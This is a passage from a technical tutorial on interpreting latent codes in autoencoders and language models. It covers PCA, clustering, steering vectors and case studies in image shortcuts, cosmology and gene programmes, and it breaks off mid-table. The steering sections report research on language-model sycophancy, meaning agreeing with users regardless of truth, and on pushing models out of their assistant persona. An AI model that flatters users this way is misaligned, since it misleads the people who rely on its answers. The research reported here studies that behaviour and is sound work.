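The matrix JᵀJ therefore converts a small distance between codes into a distance between outputs. Suppose that one unit along the first axis changes the output by 10 units, one unit along the second changes it by 1, and the two changes are at right angles. Then

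$$J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose k-means divides four codes at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3) into two groups. With ordinary distances, it pairs (0, 0) with (1, 0), because they are 1 apart while (0, 0) and (0, 3) are 3 apart. But the decoded outputs of (0, 0) and (1, 0) differ by 10, while those of (0, 0) and (0, 3) differ by only 3. With output distances, k-means therefore pairs (0, 0) with (0, 3), and the groups split the codes along the first axis instead of the second.

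This mismatch is common in VAEs because the prior encourages all active dimensions to have a similar spread, however strongly each affects the output. According to Rolínek and colleagues, training gives less noise to dimensions with a larger effect, which suggests dividing each coordinate by its noise standard deviation, a correction that takes little computation. If the axes in the example have noise standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, this restores the ratio of 10 to 1. A plain autoencoder has no such noise, but one can estimate the column lengths of J by taking small steps from many codes.

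The Jacobian changes from code to code, so for codes further apart one can instead decode closely spaced points along a path between them and add up the distances between consecutive outputs. The result depends on the path, and a straight path may cross a hole in the latent space.

Output distance isn't always better. A bright square ten pixels wide produces the same pixel difference whether it moves ten pixels to the side or twenty, because in both cases it no longer overlaps its original position. Adding up the pixel differences over small steps avoids this problem, but still gives more weight to changes that affect many pixels. Because the choice of distance partly determines which property defines the groups, a report should state the distance used and whether a reasonable alternative gives similar groups.

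### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

Researchers often present clusters in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods prioritise keeping neighbouring codes close together, and as a result they preserve other distances less accurately. Distances in the plot may therefore have little to do with distances between the codes.

t-SNE first converts distances into probabilities. For each code, it centres a Gaussian on that code and gives nearby codes a high probability of being its neighbours. It adjusts the width of the Gaussian so that each code has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then places points on the page and calculates similar probabilities from their positions, using a distribution with heavier tails. Finally, it moves the points to minimise

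$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

where p_ij is the probability for a pair of codes and q_ij is the probability for the corresponding pair of points.

This procedure causes three distortions:

- The plot hides differences in density. Because the Gaussian is narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones, a tight group and a loose group can occupy similar areas.
- Distances between groups are unreliable. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which are neighbours drawn too far apart, adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with the values reversed, which are distant codes drawn too close together, contributes −0.02. The sum therefore penalises separated neighbours much more than misplaced distant codes.
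- A continuous cloud can break into clumps. With a low perplexity, each code has to stay close to only a few others, so chance variations in density can become visible islands.

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together in the plot and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. The number of neighbours acts much like perplexity in t-SNE, and another setting controls how tightly points can pack. As with t-SNE, the area of a group and the space around it partly depend on the settings.

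Neither method usually provides a way to map a point on the plot back to a code, as Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Embeddings to Exploration*. One therefore can't decode points in the empty space between two clusters to see whether realistic inputs belong there. In a study of 16 computer scientists, they compared a static t-SNE plot with an interactive tool based on a VAE, which can decode such points. The interactive tool helped participants work out how an input would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer, but the t-SNE plot sometimes gave them a clearer impression of the boundaries between classes. This clearer impression is a reason for caution when using the plot to judge whether the boundaries exist.

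It's safer to cluster the original codes than the plotted coordinates, because HDBSCAN run on the coordinates may detect gaps that the plotting method created. The plot is then used only to display the result, with each point coloured by its group. Plotting null data with the same settings shows how many islands appear when there are no groups, and repeating the plot with other seeds and neighbour settings shows which islands persist. The ten floor-hue groups that Leeb and colleagues found are more convincing than islands on such a plot, because they lie in two of the model's own latent dimensions, where decoding could confirm them.

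## Using the three methods on language-model activations

As early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to track the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu et al., *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. Each layer adds its results to the previous layer's vector. This running sum, the residual stream, has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B.

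These vectors can serve as latent codes, but they differ from an autoencoder's codes in several ways. A text of 100 tokens has 100 codes per layer, so the analyst has to choose which tokens and which layer to analyse. The codes have no standard scale, because no prior sets one. They also have no decoder that works on a single vector. Instead, the remaining layers combine the vectors of all the tokens so far into probabilities for the next token. The model usually draws each token at random from these probabilities, so the same code can lead to different texts.

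### Adding a direction to the activations

The counterpart of a traversal is to shift the activations along a direction and generate text from the result:

$$h' = h + t\,v$$

Steering replaces h, the activation vector at a chosen layer, with h′ = h + tv, where v is a direction of length 1 and t sets the size of the shift. The later layers then continue from h′. Because h has thousands of coordinates, too many to try one by one, researchers usually choose v in advance. A common choice is the difference in means, which is the average activation for texts with a property minus the average for texts without it.

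There is no standard scale for t. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) sets it relative to the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, measured on ordinary chats. Another option is to leave the difference in means at its original length, so that t = 1 moves a vector by the full gap between the two means. It also helps to compare the shift with the spread of real activations along v. If vectors have a typical length of 100 but a standard deviation of only 2 along v, a shift of 10 is a tenth of the typical length but five standard deviations.

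The generated text is partly random and depends on the prompt, so each value of t has to be tested on many texts. Prompts take the place of starting codes. For the steering benchmark *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) sampled ten instructions per concept and generated a text from each instruction at every value of t. A second language model rated each text 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, while 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. They chose the best t on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half, because using the same texts for both would inflate the result.

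Several signs suggest that t is too large:

- Fluency or relevance drops while the score for the target property keeps rising.
- More and more answers fit none of the expected categories.
- Answers to unrelated prompts start to sound alike.
- The effect reverses, or a different one replaces it.

Lu and colleagues steered models away from their usual assistant character. Small shifts made the models more willing to fully take on an assigned role, but larger ones often produced a mystical, theatrical style regardless of the role.

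*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of answers that are neither honest nor sycophantic, where sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. On one test set, 75.0% of Gemma-2-9B's answers were honest and 25.0% were sycophantic. Adding a difference-in-means vector at strength 120 barely changed this (74.1% and 25.9%). At strength 180, only 0.9% were honest and 45.0% were sycophantic, so more than half were neither. Someone who reported only the fall in honest answers would mistake this breakdown for precise control.

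A suitable control is to add random vectors of the same length as v. If they change the score as much as v does, the effect comes from disturbing the activations rather than from v's particular direction.

One can also remove an activation's component along v, as Jeong and colleagues did with codes before their traversals. If the model then does worse at a task that should require the property, that is evidence that the model uses v.

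### Very large activations

In many transformers, a few tokens have activation vectors far longer than the rest, with extreme values in a handful of dimensions, and these values depend little on the input. The first principal component may therefore mostly separate these tokens from the others.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the first principal component's share of the variance in the middle layer of several models, using up to 128 texts of at most 128 tokens each. They then repeated the PCA without the first token of each text, and again without special tokens, such as the marker that some models place at the start of a text.

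| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% | 3.89% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% | 88.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.24% | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% | 99.68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.52% | 66.73% | 14.87% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker added | 8.79% | 8.69% | 8.72% |

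In GPT-2, the first component came almost entirely from the first position. At most 1.3% of the 9,811 tokens in the sample were first tokens. To account for 96.66% of the variance, they must lie about 47 times as far from the other tokens as the other tokens typically lie from their own average.

Dropping the first position is not a general remedy, however. It barely helped in Pythia-160M or Qwen-2.5-7B, and in Llama it worked only when the software had added a start marker. These checks should therefore come before any interpretation of a component:

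1. Compute the length of every activation vector, and list the tokens and positions of those far above the median.
2. Rerun PCA without the first position, without special tokens and without the longest vectors. Record the first component's share each time.
3. Check which tokens have the most extreme scores on the first component. If a few tokens supply nearly all its variance, describe it as a difference between those tokens and the rest.
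4. Repeat this at other layers. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component held 94% of the variance at layer 3 but only 11% at the final layer.
5. If one component still dominates, report the others as shares of the remaining variance. When the first holds 96.66%, a component with 0.33% of the total has about 10% of what is left.

The cutoff for long vectors also needs checking. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, excluding vectors more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length removed the same 0.8% of tokens and cut the first component's share of the variance from 99.71% to 2.91%. In a late layer, cutoffs of 5 and 10 reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of 20 removed almost no tokens and left the share unchanged.

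The same tokens can distort the scale used for steering. If 1% of vectors are 100 times as long as the others, the average length is about twice the typical length, so the median length is a safer unit for t.

They can also make a poor reconstruction look accurate. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild each token's activation vector from a few directions out of a large learned set. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67.0% of the variance outside the first principal component.

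The analysis should exclude the long vectors, but they should stay in the model, which uses them. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations without the first component, then added that component back before the model continued its computation.

### Principal components of personas

Averaging activations over many tokens before PCA shows how whole responses differ, rather than how individual tokens differ. Lu and colleagues did this to compare the characters that a language model can play. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and had three models answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. A second language model discarded answers that didn't fit the role. The team averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model, and ran PCA on these vectors.

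The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. It ranked the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair. On a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the model's default assistant character was 0.03 from one end. On the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. Later components were less consistent across models. Qwen's and Llama's third components had a correlation of 0.56, but both were almost unrelated to Gemma's. The researchers put question marks after their labels for the third component.

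The first component may partly reflect how the dataset was built. Many roles have two vectors, one from answers in which the model fully played the role and one from answers in which it still identified as an AI. This split adds variance between assistant-like and other answers, which PCA could find. A second analysis with 240 character traits also gave a first component related to the assistant character, so the finding doesn't depend on the list of roles alone.

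For most of their interventions, Lu and colleagues replaced the first principal component with the difference between the default assistant's average activation and the average over fully played roles. In the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.71. That is a close match in thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular, but at 0.71 a step along the component still moves about as far perpendicular to the difference as along it. Both directions worked about equally well for steering. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference because another model's first component might represent something else.

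### Reasoning against memorisation

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed a PCA plot with an intervention. They gave four models questions from six datasets, some requiring reasoning, such as arithmetic word problems, and others requiring recall, such as naming a capital city. For MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, they had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question required, then split the set at a rating of 0.5.

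PCA of the activations at the last token of each question separated the two kinds of question in every model. This separation would be weak evidence if the two kinds differed only in format, but the two halves of MMLU-Pro, which come from the same exam set, also separated.

The team then steered with the difference between the mean activations on reasoning questions and on recall questions. The first principal component captured most of this difference, so the experiment tests a direction close to that component but not the component itself. They chose the steering strength on separate validation questions, then shifted activations towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards recall for recall questions. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro in percent.

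| Model | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Recall, before | Recall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 | 33.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 | 44.7 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 | 21.7 | 37.8 | 43.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 | 16.5 | 19.4 | 25.0 |

Gains on the other datasets were mostly smaller, from 0 to 6.1 percentage points. The comparison is with the unsteered model, not with random directions, so it doesn't show how specific the effect is. Shifting towards reasoning improved arithmetic and shifting the other way improved recall, which is better evidence of specificity because a general disturbance wouldn't explain it.

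Steering also raised accuracy from 0 to 21% on 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. This result is less convincing than it looks, because accuracy could not fall below 0 and any change that altered enough answers would probably have corrected some.

Steering therefore supports the claim that this direction affects performance, but "reasoning" may be too broad a name for it. The direction could instead represent something that usually accompanies reasoning questions, such as the expectation of a longer calculation.

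### Mixed components in sycophancy

Chen, Feng and colleagues used PCA to look for sycophancy directions, but the components they found mixed sycophancy with unrelated material. They built 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair stated the same user opinion and ended with "Answer: (A)", but option A was the user's preferred answer in one and the model's own earlier answer in the other. They subtracted the activations within each pair and ran PCA on the 200 differences, keeping 100 components for two models and 150 for the third.

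To see what the first ten components represent, they multiplied each one by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible token. One end of the components favoured words such as "reasoning" and "rationale", and the other favoured words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "sure", along with code fragments that have no clear connection to sycophancy.

The PCA step itself is a likely reason for the mixture. PCA subtracts the average, which here is the shared difference between sycophantic and honest prompts. This leaves the ways the pairs differ from one another, including the subject of the question and the wording of the options. Someone looking for what the pairs have in common should examine the average difference first.

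Chen, Feng and colleagues multiplied the part of each activation that lies within these components by β² and the rest by β, instead of adding the components to the activations. Across three models and three datasets, raising β increased honesty fairly steadily, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with −0.12 for adding the difference in means. When they kept only the part within the components, the correlation fell to −0.21, and at β = 1.8 some models gave almost no answers that were either honest or sycophantic.

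They see this as evidence that the components are impure and depend on the rest of the activation. However, keeping only 100 of several thousand dimensions would probably damage the model even if every component were pure. The scaling is also sensitive to its exponents: changing β² to β^1.5 or β^2.5 lowered the correlation to 0.32 or 0.14, respectively, so the chosen exponents may partly suit these test sets. Repeating the procedure with 100 random directions would show how much the PCA contributes.

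### PCA against supervised directions and sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues compared steering and detection methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma-2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept. SAE directions were not competitive at either task.

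PCA was at a disadvantage in this test because Wu and colleagues took the first component using only texts that contained the concept. They first subtracted the average of those texts' activations, which removed what the texts shared and left their differences, as with the sycophancy pairs.

Including texts without the concept helps PCA find it only if the concept changes the activations enough. If half the texts contain the concept and the two groups' average activations are 4 apart, the concept adds a variance of only 4 along the line between the averages. If there is little other variance along that line, a topic that varies independently with a variance of 9 would still produce the first principal component. The questions Hong and colleagues studied probably differed enough in kind for the contrast to be the first component.

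*MIB* (2025), another benchmark, is more favourable to PCA. It tests whether a method can locate a specific intermediate quantity in a model's computation, such as the carried 1 in an addition. In this test, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes it, researchers change the quantity within the features that the method supplies and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. For PCA, SAEs and the model's original dimensions, a further training step selects the relevant features, so even the unsupervised methods get some help from labels.

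Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from labels, consistently did best. PCA components generally did no better than the original dimensions. They did better than SAE features, which take more effort to train, except on a multiple-choice task, where PCA did very poorly.

Later results suggest that the choice of features matters as much as the method that produces them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labels to select and name SAE features, and found that SAEs then came close to a standard form of finetuning on AxBench. Methods that don't rely on one set of linear directions have also done well. In the shared task, non-linear methods improved results substantially. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions, each with its own directions. On MIB's multiple-choice task, this method beat SAEs by up to 15 points, and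 on a Gemma model it also beat PCA.

Anyone with labelled examples should therefore start with a supervised direction and use PCA to look for properties that nobody thought to label.

### Clustering and belief geometries

Clustering activation vectors directly has the same problem as PCA. With two clusters, k-means may separate the few very long vectors from the rest. Cosine distance avoids this, but a few dimensions with extreme values can still dominate it.

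*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) clustered the directions learned by an SAE, instead of the activations, to find where a language model might store its uncertainty about a hidden property of the text. If the property has three possible values, their probabilities sum to 1, so every combination is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty, and points inside represent mixtures.

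The procedure first sorted 16,384 sparse autoencoder directions from one layer of Gemma-2-9B into groups that each span a low-dimensional space. For each group, it kept only that group's contribution to the activations, then fitted shapes with different numbers of corners to it. This produced 13 candidates, 11 with three corners and two with four.

Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on sequences from five independent hidden processes. The method recovered a separate group for each process. On held-out data, the groups explained 31% to 89% of the variance in the true probabilities, averaging 61%. These figures come from the best of many settings, and in Gemma there is no known answer to guide that choice.

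In the main check on Gemma, Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the probabilities of 50 next tokens better than the best single SAE feature in the group did. If one feature predicts them equally well, there is no need to assume a mixture. Five of the 13 candidates passed, either near the corners or in the interior. As a control, Levinson divided the SAE directions into random groups of the same sizes. Three of these groups passed the initial screening for shape. None passed the prediction test according to the reported values, although the table's caption says one did.

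Five of the 13 real groups passed the test and none of the three random groups did, which is weak evidence that real groups are more likely to pass. If both kinds were equally likely to pass, all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time. The random groups that survived screening were also larger, with 17 to 51 features compared with 4 to 26 for the real ones. With more features, the best single feature is more likely to win, so the test is harder to pass. The screening result is stronger evidence. If both kinds of group were equally likely to survive screening, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 3 would occur only about 1% of the time.

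Steering gave less support. Levinson shifted activations towards each corner and had another language model judge whether the text matched that corner's description. Eight real groups had descriptions clear enough to test, and they scored between 0.118 and 0.419. The random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, and only one real group clearly exceeded that range.

That group seems to represent grammatical person, with corners for third-person, first-person and second-person text. Even here, the judge could rarely recognise text from the second-person corner before steering. Position in the triangle predicted the next token better than a single feature did when the text was near a corner, but worse when it was in the interior, where a true mixture should have the clearest advantage. The group may therefore represent a contrast between first and third person rather than a full triangle of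 probabilities.

Repeating the clustering with SAEs trained from other seeds would test whether the same groups reappear. Some might not, because in the models Delisle and Tan examined, only 44% to 68% of an SAE's directions had a close match in a second SAE trained on the same activations.

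## Complete readings, from codes to a tested claim

Researchers usually have to combine several methods because each one supports only some claims about a code. In three published examples, researchers looked for flaws in image datasets, condensed thousands of cosmological simulations into two numbers, and found groups of genes that are active together in blood cells. They differed widely in how rigorously they tested their interpretations.

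### Zoom in photographs of lemons

A shortcut is a property that correlates with the label in a dataset but is irrelevant to the task. If someone photographs bad lemons from close up and good ones from further away, a classifier can score well by estimating the distance. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in six datasets.

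One of these contains 2,533 photographs with the labels "good quality", "bad quality" and "empty background". The team trained a β-VAE on them with ten latent dimensions and β = 3. To choose these settings, they started with 32 dimensions and β = 1, and reduced the number of dimensions when some varied much less than the prior. They then raised β as far as they could while keeping every dimension informative. The analysis had six steps:

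1. Encode every photograph and keep the mean.
2. Rank the dimensions by how well they separate the labels. For each pair of labels, compute the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the codes of one group to match the distribution of the other. Keep the largest distance for each dimension.
3. Rank them again with a linear classifier that predicts the label from the codes. Add up the absolute weights that it gives to each dimension.
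4. Traverse the highest-ranked dimensions between the lowest and highest values in the dataset.
5. Look at the real photographs with the most extreme values.
6. Have a person decide whether the property is relevant to the label.

Dimension 2 came first in one ranking and second in the other. Traversing it from −3.75 to 3.64 changed the zoom. The 27 photographs with the lowest values and the 27 with the highest also differed in zoom. One group was close-ups of mostly bad lemons, and the other was distant shots of mostly good ones.

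The traversal tests the decoder and the extreme photographs test the encoder, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone. But the extreme photographs came from the training data. The first ranking is also hard to interpret with three labels, because the largest distance might be between lemons and empty backgrounds rather than between good and bad lemons.

A smaller problem is that the paper describes the traversal inconsistently. Its formula adds the extreme values to the starting code, which can move the code far outside the data, but according to the figure caption, the dimension is set to those values.

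Müller and colleagues do not report testing the effect of removing the shortcut. Their evidence shows that zoom correlates with the label in this dataset, but not that a classifier relies on it. They also trained a separate classifier and mapped the image regions it responded to, which were brown patches for bad lemons and mostly background for good ones. These maps might come from a classifier that relies on zoom or from one that relies on the background's colour.

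A direct test would be to crop the photographs so that good and bad lemons fill the same share of the image, retrain the classifier, and compare the old and new versions on photographs taken from one fixed distance. Cropping makes distant shots blurrier, so sharpness has to be matched too, or the classifier could learn to use blur as a shortcut instead.

The other five datasets had known shortcuts, such as the silence at the start of genuine voice recordings. In all six, the dimension for the shortcut was among the top three in both rankings. This is encouraging, but the team knew what to look for in five of the six, and none of the datasets was free of shortcuts, so the results don't show how often a person would see a shortcut that isn't there.

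In chest X-rays, the dimension for the patient's position also changed the appearance of the lungs, so someone who discarded it as a shortcut might also discard signs of disease.

### Two numbers for the effect of gas on cosmic matter

Exploding stars and growing black holes push gas out of galaxies, which makes matter less clumpy than gravity alone would. Astronomers have to correct for this when they map matter by how it bends light. Simulations that include gas typically cost over ten times as much as those with gravity alone, so a short description of the effect would be useful. *One latent to fit them all* (2025) describes it through the ratio

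$$T^2(k,a)=\frac{P_{\text{gas}}(k,a)}{P_{\text{gravity}}(k,a)}$$

where P is the power spectrum, a measure of how strongly the density of matter varies at each scale. A larger k means a smaller scale, and a gives the time in cosmic history. A ratio of 0.8 means that gas has removed a fifth of the power at that scale.

The data came from 5,072 simulations in four families: IllustrisTNG, Astrid, EAGLE and SIMBA. Each was paired with a gravity-only simulation that began from the same initial conditions. The ratio at 18 scales and three points in time gave 54 numbers per simulation. Half of the simulations were used for training, seven sixteenths for validation and one sixteenth for the final test. The main model left out SIMBA because its gas effects were so strong that including it worsened the reconstructions of the other families.

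The astronomers used a β-TCVAE, the VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between dimensions. They gave five cosmological parameters, such as the total density of matter, to both the encoder and the decoder, so the code didn't need to store them.

During the search for good training settings, they kept a model only if the variance of its means was between 1 and 10 times the average noise variance σ². For a dimension with a total variance of 1, σ² must then be between 0.09 and 0.5. The rule excludes inactive dimensions and dimensions with so little noise that the model behaves like a plain autoencoder.

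#### Why two dimensions

The first argument for two dimensions came from PCA of the ratios themselves. The first component explained 70% to 80% of the variance, the second 10% to 15%, and the third less than 5%. This suggests that two dimensions are enough, but a component that explains little variance can still matter.

The astronomers then trained models with three dimensions, which failed in three ways:

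- Some reconstructed the ratios badly at small scales.
- Some had a badly shaped distribution of codes, either too spread out or squeezed almost to a point in one dimension.
- Some had two strongly correlated dimensions, or one with no apparent meaning.

The first two failures give little evidence about how many dimensions the data need. A model with three dimensions can always leave one unused and do as well as a model with two, so a worse reconstruction must come from the training or the choice of settings. The third failure is more informative, since we would expect an unneeded dimension to repeat another or carry nothing.

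Reconstruction error gives a better reason to stop at two latent dimensions. The astronomers had 27 simulations per family that differed only in their random initial conditions. The scatter among these sets a natural limit on accuracy, because a code for gas physics can't predict it. The model's error was not far above this scatter at most scales. It was further above at the largest scales, though the scatter there is tiny, so the model could be missing a small additional effect. The two-dimensional VAE also reconstructed held-out simulations about as well as three principal components did.

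#### Tying the dimensions to physics

To traverse each dimension, the astronomers encoded the average ratios from one set of simulations and moved the dimension 0.9 to either side of its mean. Raising Latent 0 reduced the clumpiness at all three times. Raising Latent 1 reduced the clumpiness about ten billion years ago but weakened the reduction today.

They then correlated both dimensions with the 28 parameters of the IllustrisTNG simulations, using the validation set. As intended, neither dimension tracked the cosmological parameters. Six of the 23 parameters for gas physics had correlations above 0.15. Those for black-hole growth correlated mainly with Latent 0, and those for the energy of winds from exploding stars correlated mainly with Latent 1. A correlation of 0.15 is too large to be due to chance in about 900 simulations, but it accounts for only 2% of the variance. Weak correlations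 are partly unavoidable because so many parameters vary independently.

Together, the traversals and correlations suggested that black holes cause most of the reduction today and exploding stars cause the early one. The astronomers tested this on two more simulations, one with no black holes and one with black holes that lacked the mode in which they push gas out effectively. If this interpretation was right, the early reduction should remain, Latent 0 should be low and Latent 1 should be high. All three happened, and the codes (Latent 0, Latent 1) were (−1.51, 1.51) and (−1.51, 1.81).

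This is the strongest test in the three cases, because it changes the physics and then checks the code. It still leaves part of the interpretation open, because latent 1 rises with stellar winds but also falls with black-hole growth. Removing black holes should therefore raise it whether or not it represents winds. Varying the winds while holding black-hole growth fixed would separate the two effects.

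Other evidence is mixed. Latent 0 rose with the share of massive black holes in IllustrisTNG and Astrid but fell with it in SIMBA. Matched dimensions across ten retrained models had an average correlation of 0.84, which is no higher than one would expect if the models shared a plane but had randomly rotated axes. The result therefore supports the plane more than the individual axes, although *One latent to fit them all* presents it as strong reproducibility. The astronomers haven't yet applied the code to real observations.

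### Gene programmes in immune cells

A gene programme is a group of genes that cells switch on together, for example to kill infected cells. DRVI is a VAE designed to give each programme its own latent dimension. It is trained on counts of the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell.

The main difference from an ordinary VAE is the decoder. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) defines an additive decoder as one that decodes separate parts of the code and sums the results. In DRVI, as scvi-tools' *DRVI* explains, each dimension by default makes its own contribution fⱼ to a gene's expression on a logarithmic scale, and the decoder combines them as

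$$\log\sum_j e^{f_j(z_j)}$$

This amounts to adding the contributions on the ordinary scale. Suppose a dimension raises its contribution to a gene from 1 to 5. If the other dimensions contribute 5, the total goes from 6 to 10, a rise of 67%. If they contribute 95, the total goes from 96 to 100, a rise of 4%. The dimension's contribution can therefore be measured separately, but its relative effect still depends on the starting code.

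A tutorial from the software library scvi-tools, *Disentangled representation learning with DRVI*, applies the model to 32,484 cells from blood and bone marrow. The cells come from four studies and have labels for 16 cell types, which the model doesn't use. The analysis covers 2,000 genes and proceeds as follows:

1. Train DRVI with 128 latent dimensions.
2. Remove inactive dimensions, and treat the positive and negative directions of the others separately.
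3. Traverse each dimension and score every gene by how strongly and how specifically it responds.
4. Score every gene again by the dimension's average effect over the observed cells.
5. Compare the dimensions with the cell-type labels, and the top genes with known biology.

A deprecated traversal function in DRVI's package creates 100 starting codes by adding a little noise to the zero code, then moves each dimension from its lowest observed value to zero and on to its highest. It decodes every starting code with and without the change and subtracts one result from the other. The subtraction is useful because it removes differences between starting codes, but all 100 codes lie near zero and may not resemble the code of any real cell.

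The tutorial prints scores for ten genes. Five of them show a clear pattern in the negative directions of the dimensions it calls DR 3 and DR 4:

| Gene | DR 3, traversal | DR 3, observed cells | DR 4, traversal | DR 4, observed cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNLY | 2.22 | 5.98 | 0.002 | 1.90 |
| GZMB | 1.36 | 6.27 | 0.0002 | 1.81 |
| FGFBP2 | 4.49 | 6.90 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| CD79A | 0.0003 | 1.75 | 0.86 | 6.24 |
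| TCL1A | 0.0008 | 2.11 | 1.26 | 7.24 |

GNLY and GZMB code for proteins that natural killer cells and some T cells use to kill other cells. CD79A codes for part of the receptor on B cells, which produce antibodies. So a biologist would probably read DR 3 as a killing programme and DR 4 as a B-cell programme.

Both scores group the same genes together, but they differ in how separate they make the programmes look. In DR 3, GNLY scores over 6,500 times as high as CD79A in the traversal but only 3.4 times as high in the observed cells. The traversal score exaggerates the separation because it increases with specificity, and anyone who reports only that score should say so.

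scvi-tools points out that outside knowledge can't bias the model, because the model never receives it. That protects the gene lists but not the names people give them. With up to 256 directions and a large literature, someone can find a plausible name for many lists. Biologists also usually label cell types by marker genes such as CD79A, so a match with the labels is only partly independent evidence.

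The tutorial uses one seed and shows no test on held-out cells or experiment on the cells themselves. *Unsupervised Deep Disentangled Representation of Single-Cell Omics with DRVI* (Moinfar and Theis, 2025) reports applying the model to development, cell atlases and perturbation studies, in which researchers disturb cells and measure the response. Perturbation data would allow a stricter test, such as predicting which dimension should change when researchers switch off a given gene.

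### A working order

In all three cases, researchers explored the codes before deciding what they meant. That is unavoidable, but testing an interpretation on the data that suggested it gives too favourable a result. The following order prevents this:

1. Divide the data before training. Keep related items together, such as all cells from one donor or all photographs from one session, because near copies in the test set make it too easy.
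2. Train the model on one part and explore it on another. Screen, traverse, run PCA and cluster as often as needed.
3. Write the interpretation as a prediction, with a number and a result that would count against it.
4. Test the prediction once on the part that nobody has looked at.
5. Intervene. Change the code and measure the output, then change the property in real inputs and measure the code.
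6. If the claim is that another system uses the property, change the property and measure that system's output.

For the lemons, one prediction might be that in held-out photographs, dimension 2 will have an absolute correlation of at least 0.8 with the share of the picture that the lemon fills. A second might be that shrinking the lemon in a photograph will move the code towards the distant end in at least 90% of cases. A tenth of the dataset is about 250 photographs, enough to estimate a correlation of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.02. A third prediction could be that shrinking a bad lemon changes the classifier's label to "good" more often than an equally large change in brightness does.

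The held-out measurement shouldn't be part of the encoder's input. A prediction that cells with extreme DR 4 values have high CD79A is almost guaranteed to succeed, even in new cells, because the encoder computes DR 4 partly from CD79A. A better test uses B-cell genes that weren't among the 2,000 input genes, or proteins measured separately on the same cells.

The number of predictions matters too. If someone tests ten meaningless dimensions at a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. With 256 directions, about 13 would pass. Choosing a few predictions during exploration and testing only those limits the number of false positives.

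### Planting a known factor

An analysis that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the property may be absent or the method may be unable to detect it. Planting a known factor in the training data shows which properties the whole procedure can find:

1. Choose a property that the data lack and a program can add, such as a faint tint or a small mark.
2. Add it at several strengths. Make it independent of everything else in some copies of the dataset and correlated with the label in others.
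3. Retrain the model with the same settings on each copy, and also on copies with nothing added.
4. Give the results to someone who doesn't know which copies contain the factor, and have them follow the usual procedure.
5. Count how often they find it at each strength, and how often they report it when it isn't there.

Two of the datasets used by Müller and colleagues already contained planted factors. In one, 95% of water birds appeared against water and 95% of land birds against land. In the other, 99.5% of handwritten digits had a colour that matched their group. The procedure found both factors, but they are easy to find because they change many pixels and almost perfectly follow the label, whereas a small hospital mark on an X-ray would be harder.

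A rough calculation shows why. In a linear β-VAE whose decoder assumes noise with variance s², an independent factor keeps a place in the code only if

$$n\tau^2>\beta s^2$$

where n is the number of pixel values that the factor changes together and τ is the standard deviation of the change in each. The table gives the smallest detectable τ for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, with β = 3 and s = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

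| Planted factor | Values changed | Smallest τ, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Tint over the whole image | 49,152 | 0.2 |
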